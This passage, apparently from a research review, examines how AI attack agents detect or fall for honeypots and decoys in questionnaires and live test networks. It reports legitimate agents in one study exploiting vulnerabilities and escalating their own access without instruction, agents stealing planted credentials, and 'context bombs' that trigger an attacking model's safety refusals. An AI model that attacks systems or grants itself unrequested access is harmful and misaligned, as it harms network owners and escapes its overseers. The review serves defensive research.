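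The 97% therefore measures how reliably models apply known signs, and it isn't evidence that they can find new ones. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) also attribute the result to a prompt with "specific honeypot-detection clues" when they summarize it in *Say Shibboleth*. The skill still matters to defenders because anyone can put published fingerprints into a prompt, and many honeypots on the internet still have them. But an agent given these fingerprints might do much worse against a honeypot whose operator had changed the defaults, or one that nobody had studied.

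Agents can also act on a false sign. Tracebit (2026) planted a fake security report that described real targets as canaries. Across four models, runs that reached an objective fell from 39 of 40 to 2 of 40, and some agents abandoned targets they could have attacked. Rouxii did not test misleading fingerprints, so its agents may have followed the rule without judging whether it made sense.

The 0.7% false-alarm rate has a related weakness, because the informed prompt included instructions for recognizing the control as well as the honeypots. The experiment had only one kind of real service, an SSH server with a weak password. According to the prompt, a server that accepted one specific weak password, but not any password, was real. A well-run company server with a strong password wouldn't show that sign, so the rate may not apply to it.

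The test included no real industrial devices, so an agent could have scored 100% on industrial honeypots by calling every such service fake. Some of the supplied signs might also fit real equipment. One rule classifies a tank gauge as a honeypot if it accepts changes without a login, yet elsewhere the researchers describe such weak defences as realistic for old industrial systems. Another classifies a controller as a honeypot if it identifies itself as a particular Siemens product, which a real Siemens controller might also do. The researchers acknowledge that they can't give a false-alarm rate for industrial devices.

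The paper's totals suggest that the informed agents also mistook services that weren't running for honeypots. In the questionnaire results, they labelled 1,072 targets as honeypots, but their 979 correct identifications and one false alarm on SSH account for only 980 of these. If the other 92 were services that weren't running, about 9% of the informed agents' honeypot verdicts were wrong, and the 0.7% false-alarm rate leaves out nearly all of those mistakes. The unaided agents' totals have no such gap, since their 189 correct identifications and 7 false alarms account for all 196 targets they labelled as honeypots.

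Honeypots were also far more common than they would be in a company, making up 1,008 of the 1,152 running services (87.5%). In the earlier example of a company with 10 honeypots among 1,000 servers, an agent with the informed group's detection and false-alarm rates would flag about 10 honeypots and 7 real servers, so around 40% of its warnings would be wrong even with Rouxii's best figures.

### Tests with commercial models

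Cordeiro and colleagues chose open-weight models to see what general-purpose models could do without special training, and they leave commercial models to future work. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of their matched comparison on a frontier model. Xie and colleagues used a commercial model, OpenAI's o3-mini, but separate software supplied its honeypot scores, so their results don't show whether the model could recognize honeypots unaided.

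The closest evidence comes from *Honeyval* (Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues, 2026), which tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, each in a simple harness and in its developer's own coding agent (Claude Code and Gemini CLI). The agents attacked imitations of 16 small web applications, with five repetitions of each test. Their prompt warned that the application might be a honeypot and told them to report it and leave if it was, but didn't describe any signs to look for. The researchers had built these honeypots for the study, so the agents couldn't have learned their specific signs in training.

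The agents identified most of the simple honeypots, which generated responses from fixed rules, but on average only 24% of those that used a language model to write responses. Averaged across the five models that powered these honeypots, the detection rates were 11% for Sonnet 4.6 in the simple harness, 15% for Claude Code, 22% for Gemini 3 Flash in the simple harness and 49% for Gemini CLI.

Gemini CLI's lead is less impressive because it also flagged many real applications. In a separate test with the same information about each application, it flagged 33% of honeypots and 26% of real applications, so its warning multiplied the odds that an application was a honeypot by only about 1.3.

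The agents often pointed to responses that contradicted earlier ones or to inconsistencies in how the application worked. They also cited slow replies. These are reasonable clues that an agent can notice without a list of known fingerprints. But the reasons an agent gives may not be the ones that matter most. Vero and colleagues found no clear relationship between a honeypot's typical delay and how often agents detected it.

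These results extend the Rouxii findings but don't replicate them. They show that commercial agents can find signs of a crude honeypot on their own, but often miss a more convincing one even when they know to look. Compared with Rouxii's unaided condition, the warning makes this test easier, but the custom-built honeypots make it harder. Both models are older and less capable than the GPT-6 models that completed the UK's hardest test network, so the newest agents may do better.

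A third experiment gives an idea of how models recognize decoys unaided during an attack. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) planted fake secrets in copies of vulnerable web applications. One attacker was ARTEX, running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. ARTEX is an open-source framework that criminals and spies have used in real intrusions. Its instructions were to be sceptical of conveniently placed shortcuts and verify them, but they included no procedure for detecting deception.

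ARTEX recorded a planted secret in its findings in 37 of 110 valid runs. It questioned the secret on its own in 7 of those runs and reported it as genuine in the other 30. It became suspicious by checking whether responses were consistent with each other. In one run, it noticed that a page always returned the same secret and reported success even when the connection should have failed.

Roh and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8, which never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs. The model could have shown better judgement, but not submitting the secrets isn't, on its own, evidence that it recognized them as decoys.

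## Does a model that recognizes a decoy leave it alone?

A model often attacks a decoy it recognizes, at least in a written test. In *Honeyquest for LLMs* (2026), Prinos, Brush and Denton of the security company Horizon3.ai showed 21 language models snippets of text from computer systems and asked what they would attack. When a model's reasoning named a trap, the study's word for a decoy, the model attacked it anyway 73.4% of the time. Horizon3.ai's white paper on the study, *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), concludes that a model's stated awareness and its behaviour are "decoupled". The results don't establish that, because the models faced no penalty for attacking a trap and some may have been suspicious of the wrong thing.

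### What a Honeyquest question looks like

Kahlhofer, Achleitner and colleagues (2024) designed the questionnaire in *Honeyquest* for people. They wanted to compare many kinds of bait without building a working network for each one. Each question, which they call a query, is a few lines of text that an intruder might see while exploring a web application. One query lists a user's home folder, which contains some settings folders, a history of typed commands, a small program and keys.json, a file the researchers added as bait.

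Participants can put an exploit mark on any line they would like to attack or examine, put a trap mark on any line they would avoid, and leave other lines unmarked. They fall for a trap if they put an exploit mark on at least one planted line, regardless of where their other exploit marks are. Someone who marked every line for attack would therefore fall for every trap and find every real flaw.

Of the 174 queries, 80 are neutral, 71 contain bait, and 23 contain a sign of a real flaw, such as an outdated web server. Kahlhofer and colleagues recruited 35 security professionals and 12 players of "capture the flag" hacking contests, and told them that some queries contained traps. They fell for the trap in 37% of their answers to queries with bait and marked it as a trap in 15%. In the other 48%, they marked only other lines or nothing. So when participants avoided a trap, they had flagged it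 only about a quarter of the time.

### What the models marked

The models came from 10 providers and made 10,962 decisions, which works out to three answers per model to each query. They answered in one turn from a single fixed prompt, without tools or memory, according to the blogger hrbrmstr's (2026) summary of the study in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*. The models fell for more traps than people did in all four types of query.

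| Type of query | Example of bait | Models fell for it | People fell for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folder listing | A file called passwords.txt | 82% | 42% |
| Web-server settings file | A line that seems to reveal an administrator page | 87% | 54% |
| Response from a web server | A fake developer token | 84% | 36% |
| Requests made by a web application | A password visible in a web address | 70% | 30% |
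| All queries with bait | | 78.5% | 37% |

The models were also better at finding real flaws, marking them in 77.6% of cases compared with 44% for people, so they were not simply careless or gullible.

The share of traps that each model fell for ranged from 61% (Kimi K2 Thinking) to 92% (Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three others). The white paper argues that more capable models are no better at resisting bait, but newer versions did better in two model families. Claude Opus 4.6 fell for 92% of traps, Opus 4.7 for 77% and Opus 4.8 for 73%, while GPT-5.4 fell for 82% and GPT-5.5 for 72%. These five models are too few to establish a trend, and none of the GPT-6 models were tested.

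Obvious bait worked best on the models, which attacked conspicuous passwords and keys 83 to 100% of the time. According to the white paper, people "recognize" the same bait 46 to 66% of the time. This appears to be a mistake, because those figures match the rates at which people *attacked* such bait in the original study: 46% for passwords.txt and 66% for a file called private-key.pem. Obvious bait therefore attracted people too, at rates above their average of 37%. The difference is that it also made many of them suspicious, and they marked passwords.txt as a trap in 49% of answers.

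Bait distracted people from real flaws but did not clearly distract the models. Kahlhofer and colleagues showed participants some queries twice, once with only a real flaw and once with bait added. Across 216 such pairs of answers, people marked the flaw 87 times without the bait and 68 times with it, a drop of 22%. For the models, the change reported in the white paper was +9.9%, which was not statistically significant. The white paper's explanation is that an AI agent works in parallel and can take both the bait and the real target. In this test, though, nothing ran in parallel, and a model could mark two lines in the same answer.

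### When a trap looks exactly like a real flaw

The models marked traps (78.5%) and real flaws (77.6%) at almost the same rate. Some queries gave them no way to tell the two apart, so the similar rates don't necessarily show a failure to recognize traps. The files private-key.pem and backup.tar.gz appear in the questionnaire both as real risks and as traps. People attacked the key file 67% of the time as a risk and 66% as a trap, and the backup 61% of the time in both roles. Kahlhofer and colleagues knew about this problem and told participants in their tutorial that nobody could say from the text alone whether one suspicious line was a weakness or a trap, since that depended on how the system worked. They measured which lines attract an attacker, so "falling for a trap" in their sense is not necessarily an error of judgement.

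Marking more lines would also raise both rates. Suppose a query has ten lines and one of them is bait. Someone who marks two lines at random will hit the bait 20% of the time, and someone who marks six will hit it 60% of the time, even if they are no easier to fool. The human participants were told to give their next move rather than an exhaustive list, and they averaged 1.8 marks per answer. If the models tried to mark everything of interest, the comparison partly reflects how many lines each group chose to mark.

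The white paper doesn't give the rate at which the models marked something for attack when answering the neutral queries, though that figure could help to settle this. People did so in 44% of their answers. If the models did so in 80%, much of their apparent gullibility would be a general readiness to mark things, whereas a rate of 44% would mean that they were responding to the bait in particular.

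It also overstates how skilled the human group was. It calls the 47 participants "red-teamers", people who test systems for a living by attacking them, but most of the professionals built security products and most of the contest players were graduate students. One of its headline claims is that every model fell for traps more often than "the best human attackers", but the comparison it shows is with the average of all 47 participants.

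### What counted as recognition

When a model's reasoning showed suspicion of a trap, the model then attacked 73.4% of the time and avoided the trap 20% of the time. It presumably did neither in the remaining 6 or 7%.

There is no comparable human figure for the 73.4% because the original questionnaire did not record recognition and avoidance separately. A trap mark meant that the participant would definitely avoid the line. A participant who thought "this is probably a trap, but I'll try it" would have placed an exploit mark, leaving the suspicion unrecorded. People may also try lines they recognize as traps, but the study could not detect this.

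The white paper's main evidence that recognition makes no difference is a comparison across models. Claude Opus 4.8 named a trap in 98% of cases and fell for 73%. Llama 4 Maverick named one in only 10% and fell for 68%. Over all 21 models, the rank correlation between recognition and avoidance was 0.08 (p = 0.73), where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the models ranked in the same order on both.

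That correlation is imprecise because it comes from so few models. A standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.4 to 0.5, so the data are compatible with a moderate relationship in either direction. A model can also leave a trap unmarked without recognizing it, just as an agent can leave a network decoy untouched without recognizing it. Llama left 32% of the traps alone but named a trap in only 10% of cases, so it left at least 22% alone without saying it suspected a trap. Cases like these weaken any correlation between recognition and avoidance.

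It would be more informative to compare answers within each model, for example by checking whether Claude Opus 4.8 attacks a line less often when it has called that line a trap than when it hasn't. The published averages don't rule out such an effect. If the models had named a trap in half of their answers (an invented figure), they would have had to attack 83.6% of the time in the other half to reach the overall rate of 78.5%. The attack rate would then have been about ten percentage points lower when they named a trap. Even that difference could understate the influence of suspicion, because the bait most likely to arouse it, such as passwords.txt, is also the most tempting.

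The white paper also leaves unclear whether "naming a trap" always meant naming the planted line. It quotes four excerpts of reasoning, and only one clearly shows a model attacking something it had just called a trap. That model called a conspicuously named file "an obvious honeypot" and marked it for attack anyway.

The other three are weaker examples:

- Kimi K2.5 described lines 11 and 12 of a server's response as canaries and then attacked line 10, which was the planted one. Fewer than 5% of the original queries with bait had more than one planted line, so Kimi probably suspected two harmless lines and missed the real trap.
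- Claude Opus 4.7 wondered whether a very old version number for the Apache web server was a honeypot's banner, but thought it "worth probing". In the original questionnaire, that version number is a sign of a real vulnerability, so probing it was the right answer.
- Claude Opus 4.8 attacked a planted web address after writing that "nothing here is shaped like deliberate bait". This is a failure to recognize the trap. If the researchers counted any mention of bait as recognition, including denials, that would help to explain the model's 98%.

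People also mistook ordinary lines for traps. Two of the three lines they most often marked as traps were jokes about penguins. Kahlhofer and colleagues had not planted these jokes, and had collected their ordinary server responses from real websites.

These examples don't show how often the same problems affected the 73.4%. A stricter count would include only answers in which the model's reasoning identified the planted line itself as a probable trap. The rate could be higher or lower.

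### Why attack a suspected trap?

Even if some of the recognition was spurious, the passwords.txt case needs an explanation. The simplest explanation is that the models faced no penalty for marking a trap. Doing so didn't trigger an alert, end the attack or lose them points. If being caught carries no penalty, a 5% chance that a password works is reason enough for an intruder to try it.

The lack of a penalty can't fully explain the difference between models and people, because people faced no penalty either and never learned whether their marks were correct. But four participants told Kahlhofer and colleagues that they felt an urge to "get it right", although they knew nobody was scoring their accuracy. The tutorial had also told participants to avoid traps so they wouldn't waste time or set off alarms. A model may need a more explicit reason to avoid setting off alarms.

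The task may also have encouraged the models to mark as many targets as possible. This would explain why they marked both traps and real flaws at high rates, and why bait didn't distract them. Some people took the same approach, and told the researchers that it was better to "mark too much than too little". hrbrmstr suggests a deeper cause, that the rewards built into models make them bad at resisting bait. Testing that would take versions of the same model with and without the relevant training, rather than a comparison of 21 finished models.

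A model might instead treat "this is a trap" as one hypothesis among several. Xie and colleagues study attackers of this kind, which estimate how likely a target is to be deceptive and account for that uncertainty when choosing what to attack. Suppose a working password has value *V* to the attacker, an alert does harm *C*, and the attacker puts the probability of a decoy at *p*. Trying the password is worthwhile if (1 − *p*) × *V* is greater than *p* × *C*, or equivalently, if *p* is less than *V* / (*V* + *C*).

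With a password worth 10 and a penalty of 2 for setting off an alert, the attacker should use the password unless it is more than 83% sure that it is a decoy. If the penalty is 10, the threshold drops to 50%. If there is no penalty, the threshold is 100%, and the attacker should try anything that has some chance of being real. An attacker can therefore write "probably a honeypot" and still use the password without contradicting itself. Claude Opus 4.7's remark about the old web server follows this pattern, since the model identified the server as a possible honeypot and still judged it worth a look.

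The questionnaire did not record whether participants who marked a line to exploit were confident it would work or thought it unlikely but worth trying. Participants could number their marks, so a cautious attacker might have put a suspicious line last. But in the overall rate, marking a decoy last still counts as falling for it, the same as marking it first.

Horizon3.ai prefers the explanation that the models' written reasoning doesn't govern what they do. hrbrmstr takes a similar view and is unsurprised, arguing that models don't "think in any way". The passwords.txt case fits this explanation, but it also fits an attacker with nothing to lose. Tracebit's fake security report counts against the explanation as a general rule, because it led some agents to abandon real targets. Even a false belief about decoys can therefore change what agents do.

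Most of the Honeyquest results can be explained by models tending to make many marks when there is no penalty for doing so. This is the better explanation for now because it doesn't assume a disconnect between reasoning and action, but the study didn't vary the conditions that would distinguish the competing explanations. Researchers could add a penalty to each trap and see whether suspicious models become more careful. They could also delete the suspicious sentence from a model's reasoning and see whether its marks change. If neither made a difference, the case that the reasoning doesn't affect the marks would be much stronger.

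Cordeiro and colleagues ended their Rouxii experiment with a questionnaire adapted from Honeyquest. They kept the target and the evidence the same with and without the warning, so any change in the agent's answer must come from the warning. However, the comparison covers only what an agent says it would do.

### From a mark to an action

Marking keys.json as a file to exploit means that the attacker would like to open it, not that the attacker has set off an alert. In a real network, opening the file might set off an alert, or the alert might come only when someone tries one of the keys in it. In the second case, an agent could open the file, grow suspicious of its contents and stop before setting off the alert, but the questionnaire would still count the mark as a success for the defender.

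A live attack also requires choices that the questionnaire doesn't. An agent with tools acts step by step, sees the result of each command and may run out of time or money. It can check a suspicious password against other evidence before using it. Honeyquest covers only the stage when an intruder looks around, and Prinos, Brush and Denton left out tools, planning and memory to study the models' judgement on its own. According to hrbrmstr, they call for follow-up work with a full harness and point out a conflict with live tests by Tracebit, in which a warning about decoys sharply reduced agents' success.

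Some of the original participants doubted that a questionnaire could predict behaviour. In response, Kahlhofer and colleagues compared three of their bait files with an earlier experiment that had put files with the same names on public file-sharing services. The three names ranked in the same order by how tempting they were in the questionnaire and by how often real intruders tried to download them. This supports using Honeyquest to rank kinds of bait, but it doesn't show that a 78.5% rate in the questionnaire means the rate would be close to that in a network. *Beyond Guesswork* (Kahlhofer and Krieger, 2026) still describes the basic methods for measuring deception as underdeveloped.

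The summary above a newspaper article by Chee (2026), *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks*, omits these qualifications. It states that "AI models often fall for decoys", but no model in this study touched one.

Horizon3.ai has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells NodeZero, a platform that attacks customers' networks to find their weaknesses. It advertises NodeZero on the download page for *Hacking the Hackers*. The white paper advises security executives to make bait obvious and "plant it everywhere". That advice depends on agents still taking bait they suspect, and they have less reason to do so once an alert can end their attack.

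## What do agents do with decoys in live test networks?

In live tests, agents usually touch a decoy within minutes if it is somewhere they need to search, but may ignore it otherwise. The largest test comes from Tracebit, which sells the kind of decoy it was testing. In June 2026, the company ran ten frontier models a total of 951 times in its AWS test account. Tracebit reports that 95.9% of the agents that gained administrator access had triggered a decoy before their first critical action, and that the median time to first touch was under two minutes.

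### Reading the 95.9%

The agents started with a low-privileged account and took 14 minutes on average to become administrators. Brucato (2026), in *Webinar*, adds that the canaries gave a median warning of 8 minutes before the first critical action. Cox (2026), in *Context bombs*, considers this uncomfortably short for a defender to respond. A slow alert, like those from the free fake AWS keys that Zeltser describes, could use up all of that time.

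The 95.9% figure covers only runs that reached administrator access, and Tracebit didn't say in its announcements how many of the 951 runs did. Some runs may have had no decoys. hrbrmstr describes the benchmark as a replication of Tularosa, an earlier experiment on human attackers. Tularosa had four conditions, which varied whether the network had decoys and whether the organisers told participants about deception. Tracebit also had four conditions, and if they were the same, about half of its runs had no decoys to trigger. In a footnote to one announcement, Tracebit mentions 599 scored runs for a different result, but doesn't explain what happened to the other 352.

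Counting only successful attackers makes sense for a defender, who cares most about attacks that work. It also keeps refusals from distorting the figure much, because a model that refuses never becomes an administrator and so isn't counted. But successful agents had probably searched more of the account than agents that failed, which gave them more chances to touch a decoy, so the rate for all agents could be lower.

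In the other 4.1% of successful runs, about one in 24, the agents may have recognized the decoys, found a short route that happened to miss them, or touched one only after the first critical action. Tracebit's announcements report touches and times, but not how often an agent wrote that something looked like a decoy. They also give a single figure for all ten models, so one model may have been much more cautious than the rest. If each model had the same number of successful runs, one could have reached a critical action without first touching a decoy in 41% of its successful runs, while the other nine always touched one first.

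### When reading a decoy is enough to trip it

Tracebit's follow-up study, *Context Bombs* (2026), shows how closely its decoys fit the task agents were given. It covers 152 runs with the five most capable models from the June benchmark. The prompt told each model to act as a security tester, explore the whole environment, do as much as it could without destroying anything, and be stealthy where possible. Some runs had no decoys. The others had one, a fake entry in the AWS service that stores passwords and keys. Reading the entry immediately alerted Tracebit. In the runs with the decoy, no agent completed any of the ten attack routes without setting off the alert.

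One of the ten routes was to read stored secrets and collect usable credentials. An agent that took this route would read the decoy just by being thorough. The instructions also conflicted, since an agent can't both open everything and avoid detection.

Because reading the secret set off the alert, the agent had little to judge it by beforehand except its name and the other details in a listing. The alert therefore shows that the agent didn't reject the secret on sight, but not whether it would have recognized the contents as fake. An alert that goes off only at login is stronger evidence, because the agent has already seen the contents by then.

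The July results are harder to interpret because each decoy also contained a "context bomb", a short text meant to trigger the attacking model's own safety restrictions. Claude Opus 4.8 reached administrator access in 93% of runs without decoys and in none of the runs with one. The model had already read the secret when the text triggered a refusal, so the result doesn't show that it recognized the decoy and withdrew. Someone who looked only at the agent's last few actions could easily mistake the refusal for recognition.

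Tracebit says it places decoys where an attacker would expect to find such things, with names and contents that match their surroundings. It also reports problems in earlier versions of the test network. Agents spotted a fake AWS, found access that previous agents had left behind, and completed attacks that the scoring software missed. The missed attacks matter for any claim that no attack succeeded silently, because that claim depends on how reliably the software detects successful attacks. Tracebit now starts each run in a clean copy of the environment.

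Tracebit warns that language models used to analyse the transcripts tend to agree with whatever the researcher suggests. A model asked whether an agent showed suspicion might report it where there was none, so people would need to check a sample of the model's answers.

### ARTEX and the effect of a wide search

In November, Tracebit repeated the exercise with a modified copy of the ARTEX attack framework, which gives a team of agents a goal and leaves them to work out how to reach it. Tracebit ran it on six models and planted nine traps, called canaries, in the account. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* reports that all 59 runs touched a canary.

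| Model running in ARTEX | Median time to first touch | Runs that reached an objective |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 1 min 31 s | 1 of 10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 min 46 s | 2 of 10 |
| GLM-5.3 | 2 min 43 s | 5 of 9 |
| Kimi K3 | 3 min 54 s | 1 of 10 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4 min 6 s | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12 min 36 s | 0 of 10 |

The agents could carry out the attack. They reached an objective in 58 of 60 runs without canaries or other traps, but in 11 of 59 with all nine traps in place.

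GPT-6 Astra took much longer than the other models to touch a canary, but that doesn't show it was more careful, because models work at different speeds and the time doesn't show how many assets Astra had examined by then. Its failure to reach any objective in November is also hard to interpret, because it reached one in 8 of 10 runs in Tracebit's October study, which had a different set-up but also nine traps. The November result may have more to do with how Astra worked inside ARTEX than with any inability to get past decoys.

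ARTEX searches widely. A screenshot of its progress display shows 248 of 349 assets tested, or 71%. Tracebit cites Google's incident responders as saying that such frameworks trade stealth for speed. In one real intrusion, an agent listed more than 110,000 users, computers and other objects from a single server.

An agent that searches this widely will touch a decoy almost regardless of how well it recognizes them. If nine of the assets are decoys and the agent tests 71% of all assets at random, it will touch at least one decoy in more than 99.9% of runs. If it recognizes and skips half of the decoys it comes to, it will still touch at least one in about 98% of runs, and the chance of this happening in all 59 of 59 runs is about one in three. The real search was not random, but the calculation shows that "touched at least one decoy" is a poor measure of recognition when there are many decoys.

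A more informative measure would compare how often agents opened decoys with how often they opened similar real assets. An agent that opened 70% of both the real and the fake secrets would have shown no sign of telling them apart. If it opened 70% of the real ones but 35% of the fake ones, it would have avoided about half the decoys it would otherwise have opened, even if every run still ended with an alert.

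One of the nine traps was a version of the fake security report that described real targets as honeypots. Agents that read it learned that the account might contain decoys, and the test doesn't separate their actions before reading it from their actions afterward.

### A decoy beside the path

The decoys in Tracebit's tests were on the agents' path, among the things the agents had to look through to reach their goal. If a decoy is beside the path, an agent can succeed without going near it. Ghifiardi tested both positions in a mock record-storage service, using much smaller models than Tracebit did.

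In the first experiment, a debugging page leaked a real key that gave access to the records. Decoys placed elsewhere included a backup file containing a fake key and an old internal service listed in the site's public documentation. A model with 9.7 billion parameters read the debugging page, took the real key and exported the records in six requests, none of them for a decoy.

The same thing happened when Ghifiardi switched to decoys that adapt to the attacker, but this hardly counts as a second result. Both runs used the same random seed and exactly the same number of requests and tokens (the units of text a model processes). Because the agent never touched a decoy, the adaptive ones had no opportunity to behave differently.

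The one run without decoys was the only one of the three that failed. The agent found the real key but kept sending requests to the wrong address until its time ran out. The outcomes alone would misleadingly suggest that decoys had helped the attacker. With one run in each condition, the experiment can't show how often agents ignore decoys, but it does show that an agent may leave them alone because it already has what it needs, without any skill at recognizing them.

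In the second experiment, Ghifiardi put the decoy where the leak had been. The experiment used a model with 4 billion parameters and had three conditions of 20 sessions each. In the first, the debugging page leaked the real key, and the agent exported the records every time. In the second, the page was removed, and the agent never exported them. In the third, the page leaked a fake key, and the system cut off anyone who used it. The agent tripped the decoy in 19 of those 20 sessions and never exported the records.

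In the remaining session, the agent read the page with the fake key but submitted a different credential, which the server didn't recognize. It may have garbled the key. It then spent its remaining turns requesting a page that didn't exist. Agents therefore tripped a decoy in 19 of 20 encounters, and the one exception was apparently a mistake, so there was no clear case of avoidance.

The contrast between the two experiments suggests that decoy placement matters a great deal, but Ghifiardi also changed the model and the task, and warns against comparing the numbers directly. In the second experiment, the instructions specified which pages to explore and where to export the records, so the agent could hardly miss the decoy. The model also had its reasoning mode switched off and could write only 256 tokens per turn, which left little room to consider whether a key was fake. A better test would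 change only the decoy's position.

### What the decoy added to the defence

Removing the leak stopped every export, with or without a decoy. Ghifiardi concludes that fixing the weakness prevented the attack and that the decoy's measurable contribution was detection. The decoy identified the attacker in 19 sessions, which was impossible in the version without one.

That describes the results fairly, but the experiment could not have shown decoys preventing any additional exports. Once the leak was gone, the agents had no other known way to reach the records, so exports fell to zero and a decoy couldn't reduce them further. A company network usually has more than one weakness. To test whether decoys prevent attacks there, researchers would have to leave a second route open and see whether the alert cut the agent off before it found that route.

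Another of Ghifiardi's tests suggests that this could work. A script gave an attacker a valid key, then made it log in to a decoy server. Within about 0.3 seconds of the login starting, the system refused the attacker's next export, even though the key was valid. A legitimate client still completed all 100 of its requests. No language model took part, so the test shows how fast a defence can respond but not how an agent would behave.

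Groups of agents gave less clear results. In one group, three of five attackers used the fake key 39 to 59 seconds after receiving it, and the system cut them off. They made 58 more requests, all unsuccessful. Some tried the same key again minutes later, so any suspicion they had after losing access didn't stop them from reusing it. In another group, none of the five attackers triggered the decoy, but six agents were sharing one computer and averaged only about five turns each before their three minutes ran out, so this result doesn't show whether the attackers could recognize decoys.

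### Other evidence of contact

In the experiment by Roh and colleagues, software redirected all of an agent's later requests to an isolated copy of the application once the agent used a fake secret, opened a decoy page or attacked a part of the application that the defender had marked as a likely target. Claude Opus 4.8 broke into the real application in 26 of 40 tasks without this defence and in 5 of 40 with its basic version. ARTEX's successes fell from 20 of 40 to none, although only 31 of its defended runs were valid.

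These figures don't measure how often agents fell for decoys, because an ordinary attack could also trigger the switch. In about half of the defended runs, ARTEX carried out a working attack on the copy instead of the real application. Its reports are more relevant to recognition. In five runs, ARTEX labelled one item a decoy while presenting another planted secret as genuine. Spotting one decoy evidently didn't make it doubt everything else, so testers need to score recognition separately for each decoy.

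*AgentTrap* (2026) placed decoys beside a real target that agents could still reach. Across eight attacking agents, the success rate of attacks on the real target fell from 95.8% to 79.2%. Most attacks still succeeded even though the decoys adapted to the attacker, which fits Ghifiardi's finding that decoys beside the path are easy to bypass. *AgentLSD* (2026) adds fake pages, files and honeytokens to security exercises and logs each contact. Agents don't need any of the decoys to solve the exercise, so contact with one is a sign of distraction, whereas in Tracebit's account it may be a by-product of a sensible search.

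No government institute or major AI company appears to have published how often agents contacted decoys in its own test networks. One reason may be that tests with a working defence are harder to build. In the RAND report *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) describe tests against active defenders as much more complex and expensive, and dependent on the defenders' skill. They argue that such realism is now necessary because agents have become too capable for simpler tests.

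On December 3, 2026, Amazon published findings on real attacks against MadPot, its worldwide network of honeypots. One honeypot posed as a server that connects AI models to outside tools, and offered fake tools that appeared to supply cloud credentials. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one visitor was an AI agent, which picked out the credentials tool within 348 milliseconds of reading the descriptions. It tried the fake credentials within ten seconds and carried out 94 actions in under 13 minutes.

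This shows that at least one agent in the wild took the bait quickly and kept going, but not how common that is, because a honeypot mostly records the intruders it fools. An agent that recognized the server as a decoy from its first response and left would look much like any other brief visitor.

The same bias affects *LLM Agent Honeypot*, a public decoy that the AI safety organisation Palisade Research set up to identify AI agents among its attackers. By December 2025 it had logged about 16.6 million interactions and found 14 possible agents, three of which were confirmed. Visitors counted as possible agents only if they responded to instructions hidden in the decoy, so the total excludes any agent that ignored them.

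### Legitimate agents also trip decoys

AI agents doing ordinary work may weaken the assumption that only intruders touch decoys. In one of Ghifiardi's group tests, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but opened the debugging page anyway, used the "leaked" key it found there instead, and lost its access. In a later test with a different model, the legitimate agent saw the fake key and didn't use it. Two cases with small models can't establish how often this happens, but the first shows that an agent can use a decoy without having a malicious goal.

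Larger models can also stray from their assigned work. Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior* describes agents in a simulated company network with routine tasks such as researching documents and maintaining backups. Some looked for vulnerabilities, exploited them and gave themselves more access without being told to attack anything. An agent that does this in a network with decoys could easily trigger one. The alert would correctly flag misbehavior by the agent, but it wouldn't mean that an outsider had broken in.

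Coding assistants can cause alerts without misbehaving. They often run on engineers' computers with real cloud credentials, and Tracebit says that they read everything they can reach, including canaries. In the earlier invented example, about 98% of decoy alerts were real because legitimate users touched the decoy only once in ten million sessions. If coding assistants raised that rate to once in 100,000, only about a third would be real.

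Tracebit now sells a feature that teaches a company's approved assistants to avoid canaries. It also labels any alerts they still cause, which can help defenders sort alerts but doesn't show who is directing the assistant. The group that Anthropic detected in September 2025 used Claude Code for its attacks, and Claude Code is one of the two assistants the feature supported at launch. When an AI agent trips a decoy, Ghifiardi recommends treating this as strong but inconclusive evidence and responding with a step that is easy to undo, such as blocking only that client for 15 minutes.

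## What changes when an agent is warned, or pays for being caught?

Warnings about decoys hinder both people and AI agents, but there is little evidence that they help either group avoid decoys. Warned attackers may just get less done. A penalty for setting off alerts should act more selectively, because it gives attackers that can recognize decoys a reason to avoid them. Researchers have apparently not yet compared agents that know about such a penalty with agents that face none.

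### How a warning affected human testers

The best evidence on people comes from the Tularosa study, in which 139 security professionals each spent a day attacking their own copy of a simulated company network. Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, analysed the results for 123 of them. Every copy had 50 real computers. For 60 participants, the organisers added 50 decoys, which responded to scans much as real machines did but ignored everything else, so any attack on them failed. The organisers also warned 58 participants that "There may be deception on the network."

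This produced four groups. The table compares their progress, including their attempts to use EternalBlue, a well-known attack on Windows file sharing that would have worked on several of the real machines.

| | Neither | Warning only | Decoys only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 35 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Average EternalBlue attempts detected on real machines | 3.87 | 3.82 | 2.90 | 0.87 |
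| Average number of successful attacks reported | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Participants who copied valuable files | 9 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The group with both decoys and a warning made the least progress on all three measures, and Ferguson-Walter and colleagues conclude that the combination had the greatest effect. But decoys alone account for most of the drop in successful attacks, from 8.4 to 2.3. The warning seems to matter more for EternalBlue attempts, where the average fell from 2.90 to 0.87. The reported significance test for that result (p = 0.05) compares the group with both to the group with neither, so it doesn't isolate what the warning added. The researchers also made many comparisons and left out most of the nonsignificant ones, which makes a borderline result less convincing. The Tularosa study is therefore good evidence that decoys hinder people even after a warning, but weaker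 evidence that a warning makes decoys more effective.

A warning without decoys had no statistically significant effect on progress. Cordeiro and colleagues cite Tularosa as showing that "awareness alone reshapes attacker behavior", a stronger claim than this analysis supports. However, some participants blamed deception that didn't exist, and one reported that the network was "filled with deception". Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suspect that the warning didn't work by itself because their simulated network lacked the mistakes and odd settings that people could take for traps.

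### Avoiding decoys or just doing less?

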